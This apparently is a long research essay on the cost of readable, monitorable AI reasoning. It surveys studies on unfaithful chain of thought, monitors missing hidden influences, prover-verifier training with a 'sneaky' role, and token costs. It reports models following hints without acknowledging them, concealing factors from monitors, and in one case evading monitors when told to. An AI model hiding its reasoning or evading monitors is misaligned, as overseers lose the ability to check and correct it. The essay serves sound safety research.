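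Sex may have influenced many small judgements, or it may have determined which laboratory values the model treated as normal. Bürger and colleagues also say the model may have reasoned about sex internally without writing it down. A doctor might likewise apply different reference values to men and women without noting it, so the omission isn't necessarily suspicious. But if the written reasoning doesn't mention sex, a monitor can't tell whether the model used it soundly or with prejudice.

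The same model often failed to credit sex and age in a second medical test with 48 possible diagnoses. The largest model in the experiments had 31 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved misbehaviour.

### When a factor should become visible

Bürger and colleagues expect omissions to end at Level 3.m once m is large enough, because a model that must spend many passes in a row on a factor would have to write about it. Their hypothesis assumes that nobody has trained the model to evade monitors, that the model has little control over what it writes, and that the text is legible. They did not test this level, and they note that a model could in principle write unrelated words during those passes.

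The original necessity argument by Emmons and colleagues probably concerned tasks of this kind. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated Emmons and colleagues' main experiment on eleven models. They gave the models difficult science questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A simple hint stated that answer, while a complex one gave a calculation that led to it.

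With simple hints, models chose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. With complex hints, the rate of unacknowledged choices fell to about the no-hint rate for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always acknowledged them. These results fit the hypothesis, but the experiment can't show whether the other models couldn't work out the hint without writing out their reasoning or were just less willing to follow it once they had to reason about it.

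Which factors a model has to write out also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues encoded some hints so that decoding them required multi-digit multiplication. Writing out the reasoning raised GPT-5.5's success at decoding them by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models learn to do more in a single pass, a factor that once had to appear in the text may no longer have to. So far, models often mention such hints even when they could have used them without writing them out, but further training could stop them from doing so.

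In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) asked seven reasoning models to make everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They added a remark that shouldn't have mattered much, for example that one airline had faced criticism over its labour practices. A monitor then read the models' reasoning and was given the specific remark to look for. When the remark had changed the choice, the monitor detected its influence only 12% of the time.

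The researchers then split the remark into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. In a shortened version, Airline A operates under licence from Meridian, Meridian hires Kestrel for ground handling, and Kestrel was fined for withholding overtime pay. Most models needed to write out their reasoning to connect the airline to the fine once the chain had six links, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed to only once it had fifteen. The monitor's detection rate rose, but only to 51%.

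One possible reason is that the model has to write to find out what Kestrel did, but not to base its choice on that, which may take only a single pass. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly suggests that the written text may be an optional report rather than a necessary workspace when adapting an answer to a user's preference takes no multi-step reasoning.

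Well-meant instructions can make a model's report worse. When Duzan and Stickland added a system prompt like one a developer might use against bias, detection of the simple remarks fell from 16% to 5%, but the remarks still changed the models' choices.

### What it would cost to name every influence

The extra text would be cheap. If the thyroid model wrote 20 more tokens about each of its 22 entries, the extra 440 tokens would cost 0.44 cents at the example price of 0.001 cents per token. But the model could satisfy such a rule by calling every entry influential. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model that did so would get a perfect score on their test, even though a reader would learn nothing from it.

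The hardest part is making the list true. The model may be unable to report a bias spread thinly over thousands of passes, however many tokens it gets. Training might help, but it can get in the way of improving accuracy. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* describes training Qwen3-14B with rewards for both faithful reasoning and correct answers. The faithfulness reward rose more slowly than in training for faithfulness alone, and the correctness reward stagnated.

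Two other projects found no such conflict. *GRACE* (2026) describes training small Qwen3 models to answer questions about supplied texts. Rewarding only the answers improved the smallest model's answers but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that rewarding faithful reasoning also raised accuracy when models had to search for information.

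However, these two projects use "faithful" in a narrower sense. GRACE measures whether each step agrees with the supplied text, and *Beyond Correctness* measures whether the model's searches, reasoning and answer fit together. A step that misreads a document is a mistake, so correcting it should improve the answer. Disclosing that a patient's sex affected a judgement doesn't correct anything, so these gains are little evidence of what a model would lose by giving a full account of its influences.

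### What readers get from ordinary reasoning

Readers can also misjudge the text that is there. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that reasoning text can convince people by laying out a valid path to the solution, even if the model didn't take that path.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences a model relies on, in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They took solutions to school mathematics problems, deleted one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. Eighty people then tried to pick which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

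In one solution, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave this distance made no difference, presumably because the question also gave it. Deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did change what the model wrote next. The test therefore shows that people are bad at predicting a model's wording, but not that they would miss an error in the mathematics. The models had solved all of these problems correctly anyway.

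In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a step's importance by its effect on the answer. They had a model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model asked in two similar sentences whether it had made a mistake. One changed nothing, but the other uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

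In the main test, which used a small Qwen3 model without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of the steps were consequential. Other models tried to find those steps from the text. The best model without special training scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models with special training did much better when the final answer was wrong. The table shows how many of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential.

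| Final answer | Consequential steps among those ranked highest | Approximate limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61% |
| Correct | 8–16% | 72% |

An argument can depend on a step that hardly changes the probability of the model's answer. Writing down a calculation, for example, has little effect on that probability if the model would almost certainly have made the calculation anyway. Readers need to know which steps changed the probability if they want to find where the model might have decided differently, but not if they only want to check a proof. Ordinary reasoning text seems to reveal little about which steps those were when the answer is correct.

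*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tested something closer to checking. It gave small models longer and longer portions of the reasoning of 12 larger models, and recorded how often the small models could then solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, answering 81% of problems correctly, but ranked eleventh at helping the small models. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked first, with 70% accuracy. Across all 12, accuracy and helpfulness had a weak negative correlation of −0.39.

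Longer reasoning generally helped more. Gemma 3 12B averaged 686 tokens and came seventh, while DeepSeek-R1, which came third, and Kimi K2 Thinking each wrote roughly 4,000 to 5,000. At the example price, the extra tokens cost 3 to 4 cents. But these are different models, so that difference doesn't measure what it would cost to make any one of them more helpful.

The ranking also predicted how well a small monitor could judge mathematical solutions. At catching the models' own mistakes, the monitor scored 0.80 with Kimi K2 Thinking's reasoning and 0.85 with DeepSeek-R1's, but only 0.47 with GPT-OSS-120B's. (The score combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of errors caught, and 1 is perfect.) On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suspect the small monitors didn't know enough science to check the facts.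 A solution written for such a reader would also have to include that knowledge, which the stronger model doesn't need to write down. No people took part in these tests.

### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Developers can train for checkability directly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, did so at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. Their method alternates between two models:

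1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. Its helpful role calls for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and its sneaky role for wrong ones that do.
3. The verifier trains again, now with the prover's latest solutions among its examples, and the next round begins.

The sneaky role keeps the verifier from relying on superficial signs of quality, because the prover soon learns to imitate them.

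The most successful reward put conviction ahead of correctness. The table applies it to four invented solutions in the helpful role.

| Solution | Verifier's score compared with the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 above | 3 |
| Wrong | 1 above | −1 |
| Correct | 1 below | −1 |
| Wrong | 3 below | −1 |

The third solution is correct but gets the same penalty as the wrong ones, because the verifier rates it less convincing than average. A model trained this way has to give up working methods that it can't present well enough. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse.

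People then had 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to be correct began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. People became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. After training with the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before either kind of training, and more of them were correct.

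But the prover remained less accurate than the one trained only for correctness, at 60% compared with 80% (Kim and Lee, 2026, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*). This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax. If a correct answer is worth 100 cents, the 20-point loss costs an average of 20 cents per task, far more than any of the token costs above.

Kirchner and colleagues suspected their result was too pessimistic because the same text had to serve both as the model's working memory and as a proof for the verifier. They suggested leaving one model's reasoning unconstrained and training another to turn the first model's output into a clear justification.

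### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee tested that idea. They first trained a solver only to get answers right. They then trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions to convince a small verifier without changing the final answer. As in the earlier method, a sneaky version of the translator wrote convincing wrong solutions.

| System | Correct on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
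|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince at the same time | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by about one problem in the whole test. Kim and Lee limited each translation to 2,048 extra tokens, which cost at most about 2 cents at the example price. The joint model's loss of 34.7 percentage points would cost nearly 35 cents on a task worth 100 cents. The average cost of translation is lower still if users rarely ask for it, as with shorthand that another model expands on request.

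The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of translation. The joint model could not reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee say this may be another main cause of its low score. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, an old and weak model by current standards. On frontier problems, a translator might have to supply many steps that a strong solver skips, and nobody knows whether it would keep the solver's accuracy.

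Kim and Lee also measured accuracy more thoroughly than legibility. The translations became shorter and better structured, but no people checked them. The solver was still wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator is supposed to keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong. In those cases, a translation is useful only if it lets the reader find the mistake. Kim and Lee prove that a perfectly trained verifier would reject every wrong solution, but real training only approximates that.

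A translation also doesn't have to show how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call it faithful if it reaches the same answer, even by another method. That is enough for a reader checking whether a proof is valid, since validity doesn't depend on where the answer came from. A monitor looking for cheating needs more, because a solver could copy a leaked answer and the translator could still supply a flawless derivation. In the thyroid task, the translator could justify a diagnosis entirely from laboratory values even though the patient's sex had been the deciding factor.

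## What the cost comes to over a mix of easy and hard tasks

A company that runs models for many customers handles both easy and hard requests, so what it pays for readable reasoning depends on how many of each it gets and which model it uses.

### Paying in computing or in capability

OpenAI measured that choice in December 2025. It trained a family of models, giving the largest about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, then used reinforcement learning to train them all on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model writes. They recorded its average score on three standard tests and how well a monitor could predict its behaviour.

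At the same test score, a smaller model that reasoned at length was generally easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. The invented figures below compare the costs of these two options.

| Option | Compute per token | Tokens | Total compute | Correct | Monitorability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 10 units | 1,000 | 10,000 units | 80% | 0.50 |
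| Small model, long reasoning | 1 unit | 15,000 | 15,000 units | 80% | 0.70 |
| Large model, somewhat longer reasoning | 10 units | 1,500 | 15,000 units | 82% | 0.55 |

A company that uses the small model instead of the large model with brief reasoning pays 50% more for computing and gets equally good answers. If it had spent the extra computing on the large model, that model would have been right 82% of the time, so the company gives up 2 percentage points of accuracy, or 2 cents on a task worth 100 cents. OpenAI calls either the extra computing or the lost accuracy a monitorability tax. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) had used the term mainly for giving up strong training pressure on the reasoning text.

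OpenAI trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the trend, possibly by chance. The test questions also resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ for other kinds of work. OpenAI left out waiting time, which could matter a great deal. In the invented example, the small model writes 15 times as many tokens, so even if it wrote them twice as fast, the customer would wait seven and a half times as long.

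The experiment varied the model's size, not the readability of its text, so it is better evidence about the downside of limiting hidden computation than about the downside of requiring plain language. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the tests, along with a way to filter out cases in which random noise hides the effect, so other developers can now look for the same trade-off in their own models.

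### One hundred requests

Suppose a company gets 100 requests, of which 80 are easy, 15 are medium and 5 are hard. Suppose also that the methods that use fewer tokens are as accurate as readable reasoning. The token counts are illustrative.

| Requests | Cheapest method | Tokens each, cheapest | Tokens each, readable | Extra tokens in total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | Direct answer | 50 | 350 | 24,000 | 600% |
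| 15 medium | Terse notes | 500 | 1,100 | 9,000 | 120% |
| 5 hard | Compressed reasoning | 12,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 25% |
| All 100 | | 715 on average | 1,195 on average | 48,000 | 67% |

Using the shortest method for each request takes 71,500 tokens in total, while readable reasoning takes 119,500. Readable reasoning is seven times as long as a direct answer on the easy requests, but only a quarter longer than compressed reasoning on the hard ones. This fits the argument that readability adds relatively little when a model has to reason in writing anyway. But readable reasoning still adds 3,000 tokens to each hard request and only 300 to each easy one, so the five hard requests account for almost a third of the extra text.

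The example's figures are in line with published measurements. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that reasoning models spend hundreds of tokens on questions as simple as the capital of Australia. On difficult science questions in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the original reasoning was 3.4 times as long as the compressed version, and the repaired reasoning 1.5 times as long. The example's ratio for medium requests, 2.2, is between these two. For hard requests, the example assumes that compression saves 20%, slightly more than the 17% to 18% that CRISP's cautious instruction saved on competition problems, with some loss of accuracy.

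Different assumptions change the result considerably.

| What changes | Cheapest methods | Readable reasoning | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71,500 | 119,500 | 67% |
| The model may answer easy requests directly | 71,500 | 95,500 | 34% |
| Readable answers to easy requests take 100 tokens, not 350 | 71,500 | 99,500 | 39% |
| 75 requests are easy and 10 are hard | 131,250 | 192,750 | 47% |
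| Latent reasoning solves each hard request for the equivalent of 6,000 tokens | 41,500 | 119,500 | 188% |

Letting the model answer easy requests directly halves the extra cost. This keeps rule (a), that any written reasoning must be readable, but drops rule (b), that the model must reason in writing. Shortening the explanations saves nearly as much, because readers don't need 350 tokens of explanation to follow a one-line answer.

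With more hard requests, the percentage increase in tokens falls from 67% to 47%, but the number of extra tokens rises from 48,000 to 61,500. A company whose customers bring it harder problems every year could therefore report that readability is a shrinking share of its costs, even as it spends more on readability each year.

The difference is largest in the case with latent reasoning, where readable reasoning would take 2.9 times as many tokens as the methods that use the fewest. It would still take 2.3 times as many if the model could answer easy requests directly. No published experiment has shown such a saving from latent reasoning on long problems, so these ratios assume a breakthrough.

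Real requests may be easier than those in the example. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hundreds of models. By November 2025, the average request produced about 400 tokens, including any reasoning, so at most 2.7% of requests can have produced 15,000 tokens, even if the rest produced none. However, the data are a year old, and the average had nearly tripled since early 2024.

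### From tokens to money

Token counts alone don't show the cost, because the price per token can differ by a factor of 100 between models from the same company. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna. The examples so far have used Sol's price, which is 0.001 cents per token. The table shows what the 48,000 extra tokens cost if Astra answers every request, and if the company instead sends each request to a suitable model.

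| Requests | Extra tokens | Extra cost, Astra only | Extra cost, suitable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 easy | 24,000 | $1.20 | $0.01 (Luna) |
| 15 medium | 9,000 | $0.45 | $0.09 (Sol) |
| 5 hard | 15,000 | $0.75 | $0.75 (Astra) |
| All 100 | 48,000 | $2.40 | $0.85 |

If the smaller models answer just as well with the same number of tokens, sending the easier requests to them cuts the extra cost by almost two thirds, because readable reasoning on easy requests is expensive only when an expensive model writes it. The hard requests then account for 88% of the extra cost, although readability raises their cost by the smallest percentage.

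Large customers already sort their requests to some extent. Vercel (2026), a cloud company that forwards its customers' requests to many models, reports that most applications with over a million requests use 11 or more models. But Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that most firms mostly use a single model. A firm that mostly uses the most capable model will pay closer to the $2.40.

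Customers also pay for the text they send, and readable reasoning doesn't make that text longer. The average request on OpenRouter contained about 6,000 input tokens. At Astra's prices, the input for 100 such requests costs $6. Readable reasoning would then raise the total bill in the example from $9.58 to $11.98, or 25%. If the whole input is already stored from an earlier request, OpenAI charges a tenth as much for it, and the increase is 57%.

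### Who pays and who waits

According to *Reasoning Tokens and Thinking Budgets* (Laurent, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek all charge the same rate for reasoning tokens as for answer tokens. A customer who pays by the token therefore pays for longer reasoning, and the developer may profit from it. Where customers pay a flat fee or nothing, the developer bears the cost.

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced software that automatically chose which questions to send to a reasoning model. The share of free users who used such models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. OpenAI later ended the automatic choice for free users. The Decoder points to the higher cost of serving reasoning models, and cites a source who said that long waits had reduced the number of daily users.

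The users who pay for readable reasoning often aren't shown it. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company deliberately hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train the text into something presentable, which could have made it less honest. Readability mainly benefits the developer, who can monitor the model, and people whom a misbehaving model might harm.

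The developer also has to pay for monitoring. OpenAI monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which its *Safety overview* (2026) says has a "significant compute cost". Longer reasoning adds to that cost, but reading tokens is much cheaper than writing them. At Sol's input price, a monitor could read the 48,000 extra tokens for about 10 cents, compared with $2.40 for Astra to write them. The monitor's own reasoning would cost extra.

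Some of the extra tokens can wait until someone needs an explanation. OpenAI tried asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had used a hint. The monitor then did better, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly at first. It improved less when it saw only the model's reply without the reasoning behind it. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. Follow-up questions add few tokens if the company seldom asks them, and the same is true of having another model expand shorthand on request.

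A customer's waiting time can be worth more than the price of the tokens. According to CloudZero, which sells cost-tracking software, OpenAI's fast mode for Astra costs twice the normal price and is up to 2.5 times as fast. Suppose Astra normally writes 100 tokens per second. A 15,000-token solution then takes 150 seconds and costs 75 cents. At full speed, fast mode cuts the wait to 60 seconds for another 75 cents, which works out to $30 per hour saved.

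At that rate, the eight minutes spent writing the 48,000 extra tokens are worth $4, compared with $2.40 for the tokens themselves. The $4 applies only if someone is waiting. A customer who doesn't need the answers immediately can get them at half price, which cuts the cost of the extra tokens to $1.20.

Some users will wait longer for better answers. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed the change a month later, after users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose lower effort for simple tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also planned to test high effort as the default for business customers, despite the extra tokens and delay. However, these users might be less willing to wait for text that only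 made the reasoning easier to follow.

### Many short calls

Easy requests can add many more tokens in total when an agent makes them. An agent that repairs a program may call the model hundreds of times, to choose a file, read an error message or run a test, and many of these calls need little reasoning. In the example, ten easy calls add as many tokens as one hard problem, so 200 easy calls add 60,000 tokens, as many as 20 hard problems.

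On Astra, those 60,000 tokens cost $3. At 100 tokens per second, they also take ten minutes to generate, and the agent can't make the calls in parallel because each one depends on the one before.

Rereading the extra tokens may cost more than writing them. If the software keeps all earlier reasoning in the text it sends, the model processes the first call's 300 extra tokens again in each of the next 199 calls. OpenAI charges a fiftieth of the output price for stored input, but over 200 calls the rereading still costs between $6 and $7, more than twice the cost of writing the tokens. Developers can avoid most of this cost by removing old reasoning from the text, though the agent loses notes it might need.

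Agents account for a large part of current use. Just under a quarter of the requests Vercel handled ended with the model calling a tool, but those requests contained well over half of all tokens. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. Reasoning models processed more than half of all tokens, although that figure includes everything users sent them as well as the reasoning.

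Letting agents take easy steps without explaining them would save tokens, but it would also remove reasoning that a monitor may need. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to, and that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that take little reasoning. Deleting a file, for instance, takes none. The monitor would still see the agent's actions, but it would have less evidence of why the agent took them. However, a model that can act without reasoning in writing can also write a harmless explanation for what it does, so 300 extra tokens per call may not add much safety.

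A company could instead require explanations only for actions that are hard to undo. If 10 of the agent's 200 calls involved such actions, the rule would add 3,000 tokens instead of 60,000. But those calls are hard to recognise in advance.

### Whether competition makes a small cost decisive

Even a modest cost could push developers away from readable reasoning if customers switched to slightly cheaper or faster models. Baker and colleagues list cost among the incentives to shorten the chain of thought or adopt designs that compute more per token.

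The evidence on how strongly customers react to prices is mixed. Aubakirova and colleagues compared the models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But more expensive models tend to be better, so this comparison probably understates how customers would react if a model's price changed. Some of the researchers work for OpenRouter or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Demirer and colleagues estimate that use falls by slightly more than 1% for every 1% rise in price, though they call the estimate preliminary.

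If readability raised a customer's bill by 25%, as in the example with input included, the first estimate implies that use would fall by about 1%, which a developer could ignore. The second implies a fall of more than 20%, which would be too large to ignore.

Other evidence suggests that customers tolerate large price differences. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, and that such differences persisted. If a tenfold difference doesn't drive the expensive models out of the market, a 25% difference is unlikely to. For many professional uses, the bill is also small compared with the value of the work, so a programmer who saves an hour will hardly notice a few extra cents.

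Customers may be becoming more careful, though. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, sees them growing more sensitive to the total cost of using AI, meaning the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and switching to cheaper models where they don't need the best. A readability rule raises the number of tokens without changing the advertised price, so customers would notice the increase only on their monthly bill.

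Developers would probably accept extra tokens more readily than a loss of capability. Customers already pay a great deal for somewhat better results. Cerebras, which sells chips for running models quickly, estimates that full reasoning improves performance on programming and agent tests by about 20% but takes five to ten times as many output tokens. Because most firms rely mainly on one model, a developer that falls slightly behind could lose a customer's whole business. A readable model that costs 25% more than its rivals may therefore compete better than one that matches their price but makes more mistakes.

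When chips are scarce, the extra tokens can cost a developer more than their price. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's AI chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests. If a developer's chips are already generating tokens at full capacity, using 67% more tokens per request means handling 40% fewer requests. A developer that charges by the token earns the same either way, but one that charges a flat fee can serve fewer subscribers.

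Readable reasoning may also give a developer an advantage. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back progress in AI. If he is right, a company whose models are easier to monitor could release them sooner, and that benefit might far outweigh the extra tokens. So far the trend is toward less monitorable models. OpenAI reports that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it released Astra anyway, with additional monitoring.

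In 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers consider monitorability when they decide how to build their models, which left each company free to decide how much weight to give it. Pachocki now calls for shared safety requirements that outside auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce. If these included readable reasoning, no company would lose customers by complying to a competitor under the same rules, but customers who pay by the token would still pay for the extra text.
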